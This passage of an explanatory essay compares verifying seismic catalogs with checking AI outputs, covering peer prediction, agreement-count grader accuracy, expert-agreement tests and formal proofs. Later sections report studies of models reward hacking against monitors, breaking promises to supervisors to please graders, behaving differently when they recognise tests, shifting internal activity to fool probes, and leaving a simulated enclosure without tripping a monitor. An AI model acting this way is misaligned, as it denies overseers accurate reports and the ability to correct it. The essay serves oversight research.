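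Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3. Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will say 3. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so the method ranks her as the stronger expert, and the person running the test doesn't have to understand the puzzle. The idea is that a person with more information can work out what someone with less will think, but the reverse is much harder.

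The method provably works if both experts answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. These are strong assumptions, and the last is easy to break. For example, Carl might know the standard solution and expect Alice to say 4, but wrongly convince himself that the answer is 5. He would predict her answer and she wouldn't predict his, so the method would rank him above her.

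Qiu and colleagues also describe a version that asks experts only for their answers. A third model reads one expert's report and estimates how likely each of the other reports is. An expert's score is the sum of those probabilities over all the other experts and all the models that play the third role. If the third model gives Bob's report a probability of 0.6 after reading Alice's report, but 0.2 after reading Dan's, Alice gains more than Dan.

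This is a problem for systems that know more than anyone else. If Alice has information that nobody else has, she gains nothing by reporting it, because it won't help the third model predict the others. Experts could also agree in advance on answers that make one another easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues suggest addressing both problems with a large and varied group, but they call this a heuristic and are not satisfied with it. The measurements of shared mistakes also cast doubt on this remedy, because a group of different language models may be less varied than it looks.

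A second approach uses only the counts of who agreed with whom. Suppose three graders each call a set of solutions right or wrong. Let w be the share of solutions that are really wrong, aᵢ the chance that grader i calls a wrong solution wrong, and bᵢ the chance that grader i calls a correct solution wrong. If the graders make errors independently, the share of solutions that all three call wrong is

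w·a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − w)·b₁b₂b₃

Each of the eight possible patterns of votes has a similar equation. The eight shares add up to 1, so only seven of the equations are independent, and there are seven unknowns: w, three values of a and three of b. The overseer can therefore solve for every grader's accuracy without marking any solutions.

*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, from the documentation for the NTQR software package, tries this on 281 arithmetic solutions by an older Google model. Three other language models graded the solutions, and the true answers were available for comparison.

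| | True value | Estimate from agreement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions that were wrong | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini Pro: wrong solutions caught | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini Pro: correct solutions accepted | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Large: wrong solutions caught | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Mistral Large: correct solutions accepted | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: wrong solutions caught | 89.0% | 92.8% |
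| GPT-4-Turbo: correct solutions accepted | 47.7% | 49.6% |

Most of the estimates are close, and they show that two of the graders missed nearly all the mistakes. A majority vote would have hidden this, because it counted only 45 of the 281 solutions as wrong when 237 were.

An accuracy of 103.6% is impossible. NTQR treats it as a useful warning that the graders' errors were not completely independent, although the correlations between the graders were very small. But the method can fail without warning when errors are most strongly shared. Three copies of one model always vote together, so their votes are perfectly consistent with three perfect graders, however bad the model is.

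The equations also have a second solution, in which "right" and "wrong" are swapped. NTQR used the true answers to choose between the two. An overseer without those answers would need an assumption instead, such as that most of the graders do better than guessing. That assumption would have led to the correct solution here.

### Agreement with experts on research proposals

For some questions, expert opinion is the only standard available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where it may take years to learn which ideas were good, if anyone ever does.

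Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with the preferences of others 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% when the comparison included only preferences that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

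The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference is the label. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on scores drawn for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. The estimate rises to 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

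The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Strength at other tasks therefore did not carry over to this one.

The models scored low at least partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, though Baig and colleagues had asked both the models and the researchers not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the settings were the same, its overall score of 60% implies that it scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would get about half of those right, so a score this low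 suggests that the model was applying a different standard from the experts'. Many models also changed their preferences when the order of the two proposals was swapped, which an overseer can detect without any labels.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. If two experts judge independently and each is right 87% of the time, they will agree about 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, because it would disagree with the label whenever the label was wrong. A score of 60% is too far below 87% to suggest superior judgement, unless the experts share many mistakes. But if one future model scored 80% and another 85%, the test could not show which judged research better.

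The labels may also reflect hurried opinions. One reader commenting online on *TASTE* calculated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered view.

Models can do much better when experiments can test their answers. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, which a separate program ran. The score depended on the results, so no expert had to judge the plans. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same results, although the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The two results don't conflict, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals. Together they show that a model's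 poor agreement with experts on one kind of research judgement is weak evidence about its ability in another.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes accept an answer without following the argument or trusting whoever produced it. The proof must be written in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

Suppose an AI produces a proof 10 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 15 working years to read it. Lean can check the proof without anyone reading it.

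Lean can do this because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof and accepts it only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, an AI or a random search came up with the step, and it rejects an invalid argument however clever it is.

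People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the original claim, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. A careless formal statement can therefore differ from the intended one at points where the function would normally be undefined. But the statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter than a long proof, and experts can read them. A bug in the kernel could also let a false proof through, so it helps to run independent checkers.

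A proof checker has almost perfect precision, unlike the other checks on AI answers. Its recall is lower because it also rejects correct arguments that skip a step or that nobody has translated into formal language. A rejected proof therefore does not show that the claim is false.

Most of the questions in this section, such as which of two proposals is better or whether there will be a drought next summer, cannot be stated as theorems that follow from agreed axioms. Software is an intermediate case. An AI can write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a computer can check the proof, but a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what the program should do.

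## When the AI system can learn to pass the check

Zhu and Beroza trained PhaseNet to match analysts' picks. The training did not depend on whether the resulting earthquakes would cluster on faults or follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, and PhaseNet cannot adjust its picks in anticipation of these tests. If its detections pass them, the best explanation is usually that many of the detections are real, unless later software has already used the same pattern to decide which ones to keep.

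Developers may train a general AI system on the same signal they use to judge it, and the system may recognise when it is being tested. In either case, it can pass the check without having the quality the check was meant to measure.

### How choosing by a check weakens it

A mild version of this problem can arise in seismology without any AI. Suppose a researcher tries many detection thresholds and publishes the catalog with the sharpest fault map. Sharpness is a reasonable sign of precision, but it also depends on chance, and the sharpest of many maps probably owes some of its sharpness to chance.

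Suppose the researcher makes 100 catalogs, whose true precision averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Sharpness gives an estimate of precision that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. The highest of 100 values is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the highest estimated precision is about 91%. Only 2²/(2² + 4²), or a fifth, of the 11-point gap between that estimate and the average comes from better precision.

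| Catalogs tried | Estimated precision of the winner | True precision of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 83% |

The check's estimate is unbiased for a catalog picked at random, but for the catalog the researcher publishes, it is 9 points too high after 100 attempts and 14 points too high after 10,000.

Choosing still improves precision slightly in this example, but it can also lose real detections. Strict quality rules make a map sharper by discarding events, and some of those events are real earthquakes, as on the Blanco fault.

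Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection far more intensively. A program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, including those that score well because of the grader's mistakes.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes a training signal

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that gave full marks without a real solution. A monitor looked for cheating, and each answer it flagged lost marks. Depending on the run, the monitor was either a larger language model that read the answers or a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Because the researchers had built the loophole, they knew which answers really cheated.

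They ran each version ten times, scoring about 100,000 answers per run. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. In the three runs where they checked the language-model monitor's accuracy, it fell by 43%.

They also simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training.

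The scoring helps explain why. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Cheating earned all 3.5 points before any penalty. If the monitor was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25, which is more than cheating earned. But if the monitor catches one kind of cheating less than 75% of the time, that kind earns more than honest work, and the system will tend to learn it in training. Random errors don't create this problem because they are equally likely for every kind of cheating.

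Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would perform during training. All the language-model monitors had been about equally accurate beforehand, but the more capable ones performed better once training began.

Better design helped in two other tasks. In one, the model could earn marks by agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses. A stronger monitor, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The model was small and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance, so developers of large systems may find the problem harder.

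### Models that follow the grader

Besides learning one monitor's weak spots, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and measures it by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intend.

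Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who valued honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. They taught these beliefs through documents because a capable model might recognise an instruction about the grader as a test.

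They used two versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before training on the documents. It became honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the documents, company leaders wanted the opposite.

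The same method showed a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more over users or company leaders, but their choices between other authorities changed little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the method identified the correct authority each time. This resembles a planted-event test and makes the measurements more credible. The o3 results show what training for capability alone can produce, but released models also go through safety training, which might change the results.

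### Models that recognise a test

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covers models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested before release. The researchers find that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

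That figure alone does not show that the model can tell a test from ordinary use, because the model might have the same thought in 96% of ordinary tasks. The figure also does not show that the thought affected what the model did.

Anthropic looked for such an effect in the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

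Other evidence is mixed on whether tests make models look safer or less safe than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in six models, which handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured greatly improved its handling if the description was right and greatly worsened it if the description was wrong.

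A newer model did respond to a simple notice. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative. The result may also be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

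A good result on a safety test is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

### Keeping checks out of training

One response is to withhold some checks from training, so that training can't fit their errors. In the catalog example, a second check with independent errors would estimate the precision of the winner of 100 at about 82%, which is the true value. If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second check would still overestimate it, at about 87%.

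Wong and colleagues' results show how much shared errors can matter. They took the answers from the runs in which the original monitor's accuracy had fallen by 43% and tested three other language models on them as monitors. Accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for these models too, although training had never used them. The estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from about 12% to 51%, and they suggest that stronger monitors or better instructions might have done better. Still, a withheld check needs to work differently from the one used in training.

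A withheld check also loses value if developers keep trying until a model passes. Suppose the check wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models, and developers train a new version after each failure. If every version is unsafe and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. Developers should report how many versions they tried, for the same reason that seismologists should report how many thresholds they tried before choosing one.

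To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulates the release of a new model using real conversations with identifying details removed. This removes many of the clues in an artificial test, but it works less well for dangerous situations that ordinary users have rarely or never created.

### Rules that training cannot change

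Some checks depend on facts that neither the model nor the grader can change. If a system tries 10,000 proofs and Lean accepts one, that proof is as sound as if it had been the first attempt. In terms of the catalog example, the check has no random error, so selection does not inflate the result. But a long search is more likely to find a bug in the checker or a gap in the formal statement, so people need to examine both more carefully.

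Consistency rules are just as fixed, but they are weaker because wrong answers can satisfy them. Experiments and later events can also provide a fixed standard, as long as the model cannot influence how people or programs record the outcome. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, whether the code solved the problem was a matter of fact, but the reward depended on a testing procedure with a loophole. Training could therefore raise the reward without producing more solutions.

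### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is responding to the grader. This matters more as the model's visible behaviour reveals less. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

Actions can be hard to monitor too. AISI told Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, to leave a weak simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only its actions. According to 凤凰网, the model refused in 64% of runs. It succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of the remaining runs, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These undetected successes made up about 16% of all Mythos 5.2 runs.

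Internal evidence can reveal what is missing from a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and reduced its reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern affected what the model did.

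Training can weaken this check as well. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a probe flagged, the model first cheated in ways the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the probe gave cheating lower scores. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift, but some cheating continued.

A probe trained on examples from three earlier runs worked better. In repeats of those runs, it prevented cheating from taking over, and the internal activity did not shift. In new runs, it still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe can therefore be getting less reliable even when the rate of cheating is low.

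OpenAI monitors its own agents with probes first, and language models and people then investigate further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests have known answers, as tests with planted earthquakes do, and they have a similar limit because they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people can record or imagine.

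### Other conditions that helped seismologists

Earthquake verification also benefits from many sensors, because noise at stations far apart is largely unrelated. An overseer can ask many language models for a judgement, but they often make the same mistakes. If the errors of 30 equally good judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging their scores reduces the error only about as much as using three independent judges.

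Seismologists can also rely on stable physical laws. Waves travel through rock at the same speed whichever picker is running, so they can use the same travel-time check on next year's software. Nobody has a comparable law for the quality of research proposals. The rules of probability are also stable, but they rule out far fewer wrong answers.

Seismologists can also easily produce large amounts of data without true events, for example by shifting records in time. An overseer can write research proposals with deliberate flaws to see whether a model accepts them. But each proposal takes work to write, the flaws may differ from those in real proposals, and the model may recognise the proposals as tests.

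A single mistake in an earthquake catalog usually does little harm. But if an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster.
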